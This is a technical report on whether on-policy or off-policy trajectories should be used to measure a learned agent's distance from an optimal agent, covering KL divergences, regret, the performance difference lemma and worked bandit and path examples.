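# On-policy and off-policy data in measuring how far a learned agent is from an optimal one

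## The question, the two sources of data and a worked example

In machine learning, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions one after another. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a controller that steers a car, and a language model that writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People who train an agent often want to know how close its behaviour is to the best possible. They commonly put the trained agent and an optimal agent in the same situations and compare their choices. These situations can come from episodes in which the trained agent acted or from episodes in which the optimal agent acted, and the result of the comparison can differ greatly between the two sources.

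The problem arises wherever a system learns to make a sequence of decisions. In imitation learning, engineers train a system to copy a demonstrator, such as a human driver. In distillation, they train a small language model, the student, to match a stronger one, the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a numerical reward. Each field uses different terms for the choice of data, so a common set is useful.

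### Terms

The *learned agent* is the trained system being assessed. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One run of the task is an *episode*, the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, written H, and the full record of it is a *trajectory*. A *history* is everything the agent has observed and done up to some point in the episode. For a language model, that means the prompt plus its own text so far. Many papers replace the history with a *state*, a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) allows for policies that depend on either.

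The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. The *optimal agent* is the one with the highest expected return, and the learned agent's *regret* is the optimal agent's expected return minus its own. An agent that averages 90 points in a game where the optimal agent averages 100 has a regret of 10. Nobody can compute the optimal agent for most sizeable tasks, so researchers use a *reference agent* instead, usually a human expert or a stronger model. Regret is then the reference agent's expected return minus the learned agent's. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure regret against an expert and do not assume that the expert is optimal, so an agent could in principle have negative regret.

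One more term matters for everything that follows. A policy's *visitation distribution* records how often that policy reaches each situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, build it up in two stages: they take the distribution of states at step t when the policy has made all the earlier choices, and then average over the steps. Two agents in the same environment can have different visitation distributions, and the formula for the probability of a trajectory explains why:

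P(trajectory) = P(first observation) × the product, over all steps, of [policy's probability of the action taken] × [environment's probability of what comes next]

The environment's factors are the same for both agents, but the policy's factors differ. The difference may be small at any one step, but it can compound because every step has a policy factor and these factors are multiplied together.

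### The general form of the estimate

Write π for the learned agent's policy, π⋆ for the optimal agent's, and ρ for the policy that generates the data. The estimate then has this form:

D = Σₜ E[ d( π⋆(· | hₜ), π(· | hₜ) ) ], with each history hₜ drawn by running ρ, and t going from 1 to H

We run ρ for an episode and, at every step, compute a distance d between the two agents' action probabilities given the history so far. We then add the distances over the episode and average the totals over many episodes. Only ρ acts, so the other agent's probabilities are used in the comparison but do not affect how the episode continues.

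Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, use the same expression as a training objective for language models, but with a mean over tokens instead of a sum. They stress that the expression contains two separate choices, which people often treat as one.

One choice is which distance to use. The simplest is the probability that the learned agent picks a different action from the optimal agent's, which makes D the expected number of errors per episode. A finer one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities the two agents give to every action and can be computed in two directions. *Forward KL* averages the logarithm of π⋆/π over the optimal agent's choices, so it is large when the learned agent neglects something the optimal agent does. *Reverse KL* averages the logarithm of π/π⋆ over the learned agent's choices, so it is large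 when the learned agent does things the optimal agent would not. Suppose that at a junction the optimal agent goes left or right with equal probability, while the learned agent goes left 99 times in 100. Forward KL is then 1.61 and reverse KL is 0.64 (using natural logarithms).

If left and right are equally good in that example, the learned agent loses no reward by nearly always going left, but neither divergence is zero. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) had this problem in tasks with several optimal policies, so in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* they compared the two agents' rewards in those tasks instead of their action probabilities.

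The other choice is ρ, the agent whose histories we average over. Setting ρ = π⋆ gives the optimal agent's data, and setting ρ = π gives the learned agent's own. Either source can be combined with either direction of KL. Piskorz and colleagues note that researchers tend to pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's, partly because each of these pairings lets them estimate the divergence from a single sampled token. Anyone who has both models' full probability lists can also use the opposite pairings.

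### What "on-policy" refers to

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish the *behaviour policy*, which generates the data, from the *target policy*, which they want to learn about. Data are on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ, so the same data can be either, depending on the target policy. Recordings of a driving instructor's trips are on-policy for estimating an average over the instructor's driving, but off-policy for estimating an average over the pupil's. A comparison of two agents might use an average over either agent's behaviour, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which agent generated the data.

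In this report, *on-policy data* are trajectories that the learned agent generated, and *off-policy data* are trajectories that any other agent generated, usually the optimal or reference agent. Piskorz and colleagues use the terms in the same way, with the student as the learned agent. Sigaud points out in *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods* that data can be more or less off-policy. Many training methods store the agent's past experience, and the larger the store, the more of it comes from older versions that behaved differently. Trajectories from yesterday's version of an agent are off-policy, but they may be much closer to its current behaviour than a human expert's are.

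### When the source makes no difference

A weather forecast does not change the weather, so if two forecasters work through the same month of observations, neither of them generated the data and there is only one set of histories on which to compare them. The same holds for any task in which the agent's output does not affect what it sees next, provided that neither agent uses its own earlier outputs as evidence. In the formula for trajectories, the environment's factors then do not depend on the actions, so every policy meets the same observations with the same frequency.

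Mikulik and colleagues used both kinds of task. In ten of them, the agent predicted the next observation in a random sequence, and the researchers fed identical observations to the learned agent and the optimal one. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose, so agents that choose differently see different evidence. To compare the agents' internal workings on equal histories, the researchers had to choose a source for those histories. They let the learned agent play and fed its actions and rewards to the optimal agent.

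A language model can be forecasting or acting, depending on how people use it. It is forecasting when it assigns probabilities to the words of an existing document. When it writes its own text, it is acting, because each token becomes part of the history for the next.

Driving is the standard example of a task in which actions matter. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a simple program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person playing. Its errors on recordings kept back from training were about as small as on the training data, which is the usual sign that a predictor has learned well. But it still left the road three or four times a lap. According to Bagnell, a small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road, and the image on the screen then looks unlike most of those in the person's recordings. This makes another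 error more likely, and the car drifts further. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the same account of robots that learn from demonstrations.

### A path of 100 steps

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. An agent has to follow a path for 100 steps. At every step exactly one action is correct, and the optimal agent always takes it, continuing along the path when it is on it and heading back when it is off. While the learned agent is on the path, it takes a wrong action with probability 0.01 at each step, and a wrong action puts it off the path. Once off, it always takes a wrong action, so it never returns. The distance at each history is the probability that the learned agent's action is wrong.

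In the optimal agent's data, all 100 histories in an episode lie on the path because the optimal agent never leaves it. The learned agent's chance of error at each history is 0.01, so the expected number of errors is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Now let the learned agent generate the data. Its action at step t is correct only if every action up to and including that one has been correct, which has probability 0.99^t. The chance of an error at step t is therefore 1 − 0.99^t. That is 0.01 at the first step, 0.10 at the tenth, 0.39 at the fiftieth and 0.63 at the last. Summed over the episode:

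100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 100 − 62.8 = 37.2

Under the same distance, the two agents are 1 error apart on the optimal agent's data and 37 errors apart on the learned agent's data. Both figures are correct averages, taken over different histories. Only about 0.6 of the 37 errors happen on the path. The rest happen in places where the optimal agent never goes, so collecting more of its data would not reveal them. Even a million episodes would only confirm the figure of 1 more precisely. If the task gives one point per correct action, 37 is also the learned agent's regret, since the optimal agent scores 100 points and the learned agent about 63.

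The average combines two kinds of episode. The learned agent makes no errors in a little over a third of its episodes and an average of 59 in the rest. Someone who watched only two or three episodes could easily think the agent is better or worse than it is.

Suppose instead that the learned agent recovers from each error by taking the correct action at the next step, which returns it to the path. It now spends about 99 per cent of its time on the path, and its own data give 0.99 errors per episode. The optimal agent's data still give 1, because the learned agent's behaviour on the path has not changed, so the choice of source hardly matters for this agent.

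A third agent falls between these extremes and recovers slowly, with, say, a 10 per cent chance at each step off the path of taking the correct action and getting back. The table gives each agent's expected errors per episode at three horizons.

| Source of data and behaviour off the path | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent's data, any of the three learned agents | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
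| Learned agent's data, recovers at the next step | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| Learned agent's data, 10 per cent chance of recovery per step | 0.40 | 8.4 | 90 |
| Learned agent's data, never recovers | 0.53 | 37 | 901 |

The three learned agents look the same on the optimal agent's data because they behave identically in every state the optimal agent visits. For the agent that never recovers, the ratio of errors on its own data to errors on the optimal agent's data grows with the horizon, from about 5 over 10 steps to about 90 over 1,000. For the agent that recovers slowly, the ratio levels off at about 9. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes the fast growth of errors to the learner's inability to get back on track. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, total errors can grow with the square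 of the horizon.

The literature often uses "recovery" in a different sense. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter as the largest loss of expected return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the path, with one point per correct action, that loss is 1 for all three learned agents, because the expert misses a single point and walks back. The parameter describes the task and the expert. Whether the count is 1 or 37 depends on what the learned agent does after a mistake, and it may do the wrong thing even when mistakes are easy to correct.

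### Four views on which data to use

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from cases like this. One view, which goes back to Ross and colleagues, is that the histories should come from the learned agent, because those are the situations it will face. A second view, for which Foster and colleagues supply the main theoretical support, is that the optimal agent's data can be enough if the distance is well chosen and the learned agent's policy comes from a suitable class. A third is that researchers can use whichever source is more convenient, because importance weights can correct for the difference. These weights count each trajectory more or less heavily according to how likely the other agent was to produce it. A fourth view is that the data should cover more situations than either agent would normally reach. Mikulik and colleagues had a similar concern, as they expected the main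 difficulty with more complex agents to be finding trajectories that cover enough of the possible experiences.

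## What each source of data measures exactly

On the 100-step path, the learned agent that never recovers is 1 error away from the optimal agent on one source of data and 37 on the other. Neither count measures how much the two agents' whole episodes differ, and relating either count to lost reward requires a further argument. The chain rule for KL divergence connects step-by-step comparisons to a comparison of whole trajectories, and the performance difference lemma connects them to regret. Both results work with either source of data, but the source determines which distance to use and what else the researcher has to know.

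### From single steps to whole trajectories

KL divergence can compare trajectories as well as actions. Write P⋆ for a trajectory's probability when the optimal agent acts and P for its probability when the learned agent acts. Forward KL between trajectories is then:

KL(P⋆ ‖ P) = E[ log P⋆(trajectory) − log P(trajectory) ], with the trajectory drawn by running π⋆

If an observer watches an episode without knowing which of the two agents is acting, the difference of logarithms is the strength of the evidence that the optimal agent is acting. Forward KL is the average strength of that evidence when the optimal agent is in fact acting.

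Taking logarithms turns the product of policy and environment factors into a sum, and the environment's terms cancel in the subtraction:

log P⋆(trajectory) − log P(trajectory) = Σₜ [ log π⋆(aₜ | hₜ) − log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Now hold a history fixed and average over the action that the optimal agent takes there. The result is, by definition, the forward KL between the two agents' action probabilities at that history. Averaging over the histories, which the optimal agent also produced, gives the chain rule:

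KL(P⋆ ‖ P) = Σₜ E[ KL( π⋆(· | hₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ) ) ], with histories from the optimal agent

Exchanging the two agents gives the reverse version:

KL(P ‖ P⋆) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π⋆(· | hₜ) ) ], with histories from the learned agent

Forward KL, added up over the optimal agent's episodes, therefore equals the forward KL between whole episodes. Likewise, reverse KL added up over the learned agent's episodes equals the reverse KL between whole episodes. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives the rule for controllers with simple linear dynamics, and Piskorz and colleagues prove both versions for language models. Neither version requires a model of the environment, because the environment's terms cancel.

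The rule applies to sums over an episode. If all episodes have the same length H, the mean per step is that sum divided by H. But language models write answers of different lengths, and many training programs average over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers. A token in a 10-token answer then counts a hundred times as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer, and Piskorz and colleagues point out that the result is generally no longer proportional to the divergence between whole answers.

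A small divergence between trajectories also limits regret. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, two agents' expected returns differ by at most H × √(KL/2). On the 100-step path the forward KL is 100 × (−log 0.99), or about 1.005, so regret cannot exceed 71 points. This limit is the same for all three learned agents, even though the one that never recovers loses 37 points and the one that recovers at once loses 1.

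*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that recordings of the optimal agent are almost enough to measure forward KL, because the researcher only has to look up the probability π that the learned agent gives to each recorded action. The average of −log π over those actions equals forward KL plus the optimal agent's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. The entropy does not depend on the learned agent, so the average ranks learned agents correctly. It does not give the size of the gap, since an average of 2 could come from a poor copy of a predictable optimal agent or a perfect copy of an unpredictable one. If the optimal agent always takes the same action in the same situation, its entropy is zero and the average equals forward KL.

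Reverse KL requires the optimal agent's probabilities for actions that the learned agent chose, in situations that the learned agent reached. For this purpose, *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) assumes an interactive expert, whom researchers can question about any situation. A human driver can say what to do in a skid but cannot give a probability for every steering angle. A teacher language model can supply the probabilities, but storing all of them takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary has about 151,000 tokens, as in the Qwen3 models. Looking up only the probability of the token that the student wrote takes less memory. *OPRD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting estimate is right on average, but that its noise shrinks more slowly than the training signal as the student approaches the teacher.

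### Crossed pairings

A two-step example shows what happens when the direction of the KL divergence does not match the source of the data. Suppose several routes are equally good, and at the first junction the optimal agent turns left with probability 0.9 and the learned agent with probability 0.5. The agents behave identically after a left turn, but a right turn leads to a second junction, where the optimal agent turns left with probability 0.9 and the learned agent with probability 0.1.

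Forward KL is 0.368 at the first junction and reverse KL is 0.511. At the second junction both are 1.758. The optimal agent reaches the second junction in a tenth of its episodes and the learned agent in half of them, which gives four different totals:

| Histories from | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | 0.368 + 0.1 × 1.758 = 0.544 | 0.511 + 0.1 × 1.758 = 0.687 |
| Learned agent | 0.368 + 0.5 × 1.758 = 1.247 | 0.511 + 0.5 × 1.758 = 1.390 |

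Only three trajectories are possible here, so we can easily check the totals against the trajectories' probabilities. The forward KL between trajectories is 0.544 and the reverse KL is 1.390. The crossed totals, 0.687 and 1.247, match neither. The chain rule works because the same agent supplies the history and the next action, which together make up one of its trajectories. In a crossed pairing, one agent supplies the history and the other supplies the action we average over, so the terms do not combine into an average over either agent's episodes.

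The crossed totals are still proper averages, and each measures something reasonable to ask about. Forward KL on the learned agent's histories measures how much the learned agent neglects the optimal agent's choices in situations the learned agent reaches. Reverse KL on the optimal agent's histories measures how much the learned agent, if placed in the optimal agent's situations, would do things the optimal agent would not.

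Ke and colleagues also derive a guarantee from a crossed pairing, the average forward KL per step on the learned agent's histories. This average limits the *total variation* between the two agents' trajectories, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The total variation is at most H times the square root of the average, although the average is not itself a divergence between trajectories.

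All four totals are zero in exactly the same case. If two agents agree at the start and at every history that one of them can reach, they produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. The choice of pairing therefore affects the size of the total only when the copy is imperfect.

### Regret from either source

KL measures how differently two agents choose, which may have little to do with how much less reward one of them earns. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to match a larger one on mathematics problems that it often failed. The KL per token fell throughout training, but accuracy on a test of 30 competition problems did not improve in any version of the experiment and usually fell. The larger model was not an optimal agent and the test was small, so the result only suggests that a lower KL need not mean a higher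 score.

The performance difference lemma gives the loss of reward itself, using two quantities. An agent's *value* at a history is its expected return from there to the end of the episode. Its *advantage* for an action is the change in expected return if it takes that action once and then behaves as usual, compared with behaving as usual throughout. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the lemma for any two policies. Their version discounts later rewards, but versions for episodes of H steps are now common, as *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) notes.

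The proof is short. Let one agent act and use the other agent's values to judge each step. On average, the judging agent's advantage for an action is

reward at this step + value at the next history − value at this history

In the sum of the advantages over an episode, the value at each later history appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the total reward minus the value at the start. The total reward averages to the acting agent's expected return, and the starting value is the judging agent's expected return. On average, the summed advantages therefore equal the acting agent's expected return minus the judging agent's.

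Either agent can do the acting. Write A⋆ for the optimal agent's advantages and A^π for the learned agent's:

Regret = −Σₜ E[ A⋆(hₜ, aₜ) ], with histories and actions from the learned agent

Regret = Σₜ E[ A^π(hₜ, aₜ) ], with histories and actions from the optimal agent

Both formulas are exact, so neither source of data is biased in itself. On the 100-step path, the agent that never recovers makes 37.2 errors per episode in its own data. Under the optimal agent's values, each error loses 1 point, because the optimal agent would start scoring again at the next step, so the regret is 37.2 × 1. In the optimal agent's data, the expected number of errors is only 1, but an error usually loses more under the learned agent's values, which include the points this agent goes on to lose afterward. An error at the first step loses about 63 points, because the agent never recovers, and an error at the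 last step loses 1. The average loss is 37.2 points per error, so the regret is 1 × 37.2.

The optimal agent's advantages are never above zero, so each term in the learned agent's data is either zero or a loss, and the terms show where in the episode the agent lost reward. The learned agent's advantages for the optimal agent's actions can be positive or negative. In chess, for example, a strong player's sacrifice may be a bad move for a beginner who cannot follow it up. Positive and negative terms can partly cancel, and a single term may be misleading even though the total is right.

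### How hard the advantages are to get

In a small task, a computer can work out the optimal agent's values at every history, which makes the formula for the learned agent's data easy to use. In a larger task, someone has to return the environment to a situation the learned agent reached, let the optimal or reference agent finish the episode from there, and repeat this often enough to get a stable average. A human expert can name the right action in many such situations but will rarely play out thousands of endings. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) lists access to the environment and an expert who will answer questions as the requirements for learning in this way.

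When the data come from the optimal agent, the advantages to estimate are those of the learned agent, which is usually available to run. A researcher can restart the learned agent from points along the optimal agent's trajectories and let it finish. This is fairly easy with language models because the text so far is the whole history. The learned agent can complete a partial answer by the optimal agent as many times as necessary, and a program can check the results. The method requires running the learned agent because recordings of the optimal agent do not show what the learned agent would do after leaving the recorded trajectory.

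Measurements that use only recordings of the expert must allow for every value function the learned agent might have. Swamy and colleagues call this set far more complex, because it must reflect both the environment and the choices of any possible policy. Even if the learned agent matches the expert to within ε per step under the worst such function, its regret can grow in proportion to εH². If the agent is matched on its own data, using the expert's value functions, regret is at most on the order of εH times a constant that reflects how much one mistake can reduce the expert's return.

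Researchers often train a second network to estimate values, and its errors carry over into the advantages. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to complete tasks on websites, starting from a success rate of about 31 per cent. When the advantages relied only on one-step estimates from the value network, success fell to about 25 per cent early in training, which they attribute to the network's poor calibration. Success later recovered to about 37 per cent with that version, while the full method, which also used the rewards collected by the end of each episode, reached 43 per cent.

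Kakade and Langford warn against judging optimality by combining the learned agent's data with the learned agent's own advantages, although these are the easiest to get. They call the problem a "measure mismatch". The learned agent may have little to gain from any change in the situations it visits often, but a great deal to gain in situations that it hardly ever visits and the optimal agent visits all the time. Regret depends on the gains in the situations the optimal agent visits.

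Anyone who can run both agents and observe the rewards can measure the gap without the lemma, by subtracting one agent's average return from the other's. The lemma is more useful when the goal is to find which decisions caused the loss, or when only one agent can act freely.

### Why reverse KL is often infinite

An optimal agent often takes one fixed action after each history and gives every other action a probability of zero. If the learned agent ever takes a different action, the reverse KL at that history contains the logarithm of a positive number divided by zero, so the total is infinite whether the agent errs once in a million steps or at every step.

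Reverse KL is infinite if the learned agent can take an action that the optimal agent would never take, because an observer who sees that action knows for certain that the learned agent is acting, and no finite amount of evidence gives certainty. Forward KL has the opposite weakness. It is infinite if the learned agent gives zero probability to something the optimal agent does, but it stays finite if the learned agent gives every action at least a small probability.

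Language models normally give every token some probability, so the reverse KL between them is finite, but it can depend heavily on very small probabilities. Piskorz and colleagues give an example in which the student assigns a probability of one half to each of two tokens. Lowering the teacher's probability for one of them from one in a million to one in a billion adds about 3.5 to the reverse KL, although the teacher would not generate that token in practice in either case.

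Researchers who want a finite measure on the learned agent's data can use several substitutes. The simplest is the disagreement rate, which is the expected number of errors divided by the number of steps. It requires only the optimal agent's action in each situation, which a human expert can often give, but it counts harmless and disastrous differences equally. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that regret is at most the expected number of disagreements times a multiplier. The multiplier is H on the expert's data, and on the learned agent's data it is the recoverability parameter that Foster and colleagues use, which is 1 on the 100-step path. Regret itself is a second substitute, and it weighs each difference by how much reward it loses.

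A third option is to soften the optimal agent. The researcher adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward, and the optimal agent for the new total gives every action a probability that rises with its value. A setting called the *temperature* controls the size of the bonus. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) shows that for any fixed temperature these probabilities stay above a positive minimum, so reverse KL is finite. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the softened optimal policy is also unique, which removes the problem of ties between optimal policies.

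Softening also joins the two results in this section. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) states the relation for discounted rewards, and for an episode of H steps it becomes:

Regret including the bonus = temperature × Σₜ E[ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π_soft(· | hₜ) ) ], with histories from the learned agent

By the chain rule, the sum on the right is the reverse KL between whole trajectories. Reverse KL to a softened optimal agent on the learned agent's data therefore exactly measures lost reward, if the bonus counts as reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a corresponding expression on the optimal agent's data, which compares the learned agent with a softened policy built from the learned agent's own values.

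Softening the optimal agent makes the standard depend on the temperature. If the right action in a single choice earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing, a learned agent that errs 1 per cent of the time has an ordinary regret of 0.01. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, its reverse KL is 0.044, 0.94 and 9.9. Multiplying these values by the temperature gives 0.0044, 0.0094 and 0.0099, which approach the ordinary regret as the temperature falls. A reverse KL to a softened agent therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature.

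The table sets out the main combinations.

| Source of data | Distance | What it measures | What the researcher must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | Forward KL | Forward KL between trajectories | Learned agent's probabilities for the recorded actions, and the optimal agent's entropy |
| Learned agent | Reverse KL | Reverse KL between trajectories; infinite if the learned agent does anything the optimal agent never does | Optimal agent's probabilities wherever the learned agent goes |
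| Either, with the other direction of KL | Crossed KL | Average difference in choices, but no divergence between trajectories | Both agents' probabilities at each history |
| Either | Disagreement rate | How often the actions differ | Both agents' actions at each history |
| Learned agent | Optimal agent's advantages | Regret | Optimal agent's values wherever the learned agent goes |
| Optimal agent | Learned agent's advantages | Regret | Learned agent's values along the optimal agent's route |
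| Learned agent | Reverse KL to a softened optimal agent, times the temperature | Regret including the bonus | The softened policy and its temperature |

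## Experiments in which the optimal agent can be computed

For some small tasks, researchers can compute the optimal agent exactly and look up what it would do given any history, regardless of who produced that history. Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind compared trained networks with optimal agents on 14 such tasks. They took histories from different sources for different measurements, and later studies made other choices.

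### Meta-training and Bayes-optimal agents

*Meta-training* trains a network on many variants of a task, and in each episode the network has to infer which variant it faces. Suppose the task is to predict the tosses of a biased coin. At the start of each episode, a program draws the coin's bias from a fixed distribution, the *prior*, without revealing it to the network. The network predicts the tosses one at a time and receives each result before it predicts the next. Training changes the network's weights slowly, over millions of steps, so within an episode the network has to adapt through its memory.

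A *Bayes-optimal* agent has the highest expected return when the hidden quantities are drawn from the prior. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every observation. If a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 (a Beta(1,1) prior), an agent that has seen h heads in n tosses gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. After heads, tails, heads, that probability is 3/5. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the agent needs to remember only h and n.

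Which predictor is optimal depends on the prior. *Learning Source Structure*, a 2026 paper, measures the gap between transformers and a Bayesian predictor both with hidden parameters drawn from the full prior and with some of those parameters fixed. No predictor can beat the Bayesian one on average over the full prior, but a transformer can do better than it when some parameters are fixed.

The optimal agent is harder to compute for bandits than for coins because the agent's choices determine what it learns. Looking ahead through every sequence of pulls and payoffs quickly becomes too much work, so Mikulik and colleagues used *Gittins indices*. An arm's index is the highest fee per pull at which continuing to play it would still be worthwhile, and the agent always pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm the agent knows little about has an index above its average payoff, because what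 the agent learns from it may be useful later.

According to *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026), the Gittins index rule is optimal when the game never ends and later rewards count for steadily less. The DeepMind games stopped after 20 pulls, with each reward counting 5 per cent less than the one before. In an endless game with that discount, about 36 per cent of the total weight falls after the twentieth pull. New information is worthless on the last pull of a finite game, but the index for an endless game still includes a value for it. The index agent may therefore have been slightly suboptimal.

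The optimal agent can be computed for only a few tasks. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, reports that the bandit researcher Tor Lattimore called the setting the "miraculous case", in contrast to more general problems where nobody can compute the optimal policy. The area chair who recommended accepting the paper by Mikulik and colleagues doubted that such tasks resemble important problems.

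### Comparing behaviour when several policies are optimal

In the ten prediction tasks, the networks predicted coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential and normal distributions. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task and tested each network on 500 episodes of 20 steps. They gave the network and the optimal agent the same observations and summed the forward KL over the steps of an episode. The hidden parameters are drawn from the prior that the optimal agent uses, so the optimal agent's predictions give the exact probability of each sequence. The sum is therefore the forward KL between whole sequences, by the chain rule.

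The trained networks' predictions were, in the paper's words, "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal ones. Networks that could see only the last few observations did much worse. In some tasks they did almost as well as the networks with memory when the window was as long as the episode, but in others their performance levelled off at a lower level.

The same distance does not work for bandits. Suppose both arms have a Beta(1,1) prior, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 before the first pull and neither is better. One optimal agent always starts with arm 1. A learned agent picks its first arm at random and plays optimally afterwards. At the first pull, the forward KL is log(1/0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the reverse KL is infinite, yet the learned agent loses no reward. A learned agent that always starts with arm 2 and then plays optimally is equally good, but its forward KL is infinite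 too.

Such ties also occur outside bandits. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a guaranteed payoff of zero and a gamble that averages zero. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between the two, so any mixture of them is optimal.

One repair is to compare the learned agent with whichever optimal policy is closest to it. At a given history, the smallest possible forward KL is

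min KL = −log( learned agent's total probability for all the optimal actions )

For the random starter this is −log 1 = 0. This fix works on any fixed set of histories, but ties also make "the optimal agent's data" ambiguous, because more than one agent is optimal. Data from the optimal agent that starts with arm 1 contain no history that begins with arm 2. A learned agent that always starts with arm 2 may also be optimal, but every comparison after the first pull would use a history it never reaches.

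Mikulik and colleagues also compared rewards. The network and the optimal agent each played their own episodes, and the distance was the absolute difference between their average total rewards. This distance is zero for any two optimal policies, even if they play differently. The trained networks were again close to the optimal agent. A small drawback of taking the absolute value is that it doesn't distinguish a network that slightly beat an imperfect index agent from one that fell slightly short.

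### Whose histories the internal comparison used

The DeepMind team also tested whether the networks reached their answers the same way as the optimal agent. They trained a small network to translate one agent's memory state into the other's, and did this in both directions. They then measured how far the translated state was from the true one, and how much an agent's output changed when it acted from the translated state.

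In the bandit tasks, the shared histories for this comparison always came from the fully trained agent's play, even when the researchers were examining a partly trained or untrained network.

The fully trained network generated these trajectories, so they are on-policy for that network but off-policy for both the half-trained network and the optimal agent. Because the fully trained network plays almost optimally, the half-trained network is tested on data close to what the optimal agent would produce. If the half-trained network tends to stick with a bad arm, the trajectories contain few of the long losing runs that this habit would produce. However, every version of the network is tested on the same histories, so any change in the score during training must come from the network.

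Translating the trained networks' states into the optimal agent's states worked well, and acting from the translated states changed the output very little. Translating in the opposite direction sometimes changed the outputs noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remember more than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the optimal agent in the same state, but they may put a network in two different states, and a translator given only the optimal agent's state can produce only one of them.

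In bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks could often be translated about as well as those of trained ones. An untrained recurrent network tends to give every history its own pattern of activity, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from that pattern. A good translation of states is therefore weak evidence of optimal behaviour unless the outputs also match.

A reviewer asked Mikulik and colleagues whether the results would differ if the optimal agent generated the histories. They replied that the numbers changed slightly and the conclusions did not, but gave no figures. One would expect this from networks that already play almost optimally. It is weak evidence about half-trained networks, for which a test on their own trajectories would have been more informative.

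The caveat about covering enough possible experiences applies even to these small games. With two arms, two possible payoffs and 20 pulls, an agent might have to choose after any of about 370 billion different histories. The optimal agent needs only the numbers of successes and failures on each arm, which can take 8,855 different combinations. Five hundred episodes supply 10,000 histories, many of them repeats. That may be enough to check an agent that keeps only the counts, but a network that also keeps the order of the results could behave oddly on histories that weren't in the test.

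### A three-pull game

A shorter game shows what the optimal agent's data can miss. An agent gets three pulls, each on one of two arms with Beta(1,1) priors. Each success earns 1 point, with no discounting. All the agents pull arm 1 first.

If the first pull succeeds, the optimal agent stays with arm 1. If it fails, arm 1's expected payoff drops to 1/3 while arm 2's is still 1/2. Over the last two pulls, switching earns 1 point on average and staying earns 5/6. The optimal agent therefore always switches after failing on the first pull, so it never reaches the last pull with two failures on the same arm, however it breaks ties.

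The optimal agent's data contain first failures, so they are enough to detect an agent that always repeats a failed arm. An agent that rarely makes this mistake but then persists in it is harder to detect. For example, two learned agents might both repeat arm 1 after a first failure with probability 0.1. After a second failure, one switches to arm 2 and the other pulls arm 1 again. Both play optimally everywhere else.

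Both agents reach the second failure in one episode out of 30, since 0.5 × 0.1 × 2/3 = 1/30. Arm 1's expected reward is then 1/4 and arm 2's is 1/2, so choosing arm 1 again lowers the expected reward by another 1/4 of a point.

| Measure, per episode | Optimal agent | Switches after a second failure | Persists after a second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the optimal agent's data | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
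| Errors on the agent's own data | 0 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Average return | 1.667 | 1.658 | 1.650 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Shortfall from always pulling the better arm | 0.333 | 0.342 | 0.350 |

The agent that persists has twice the regret of the other, but the two are identical on the optimal agent's data. Comparing returns can distinguish them, but only with a lot of data. Returns in this game have a standard deviation of about 1, so an average over 500 episodes has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than either agent's regret. Mikulik and colleagues reduced this noise by replacing the sampled rewards with their expected values, which they could calculate from the hidden payoffs.

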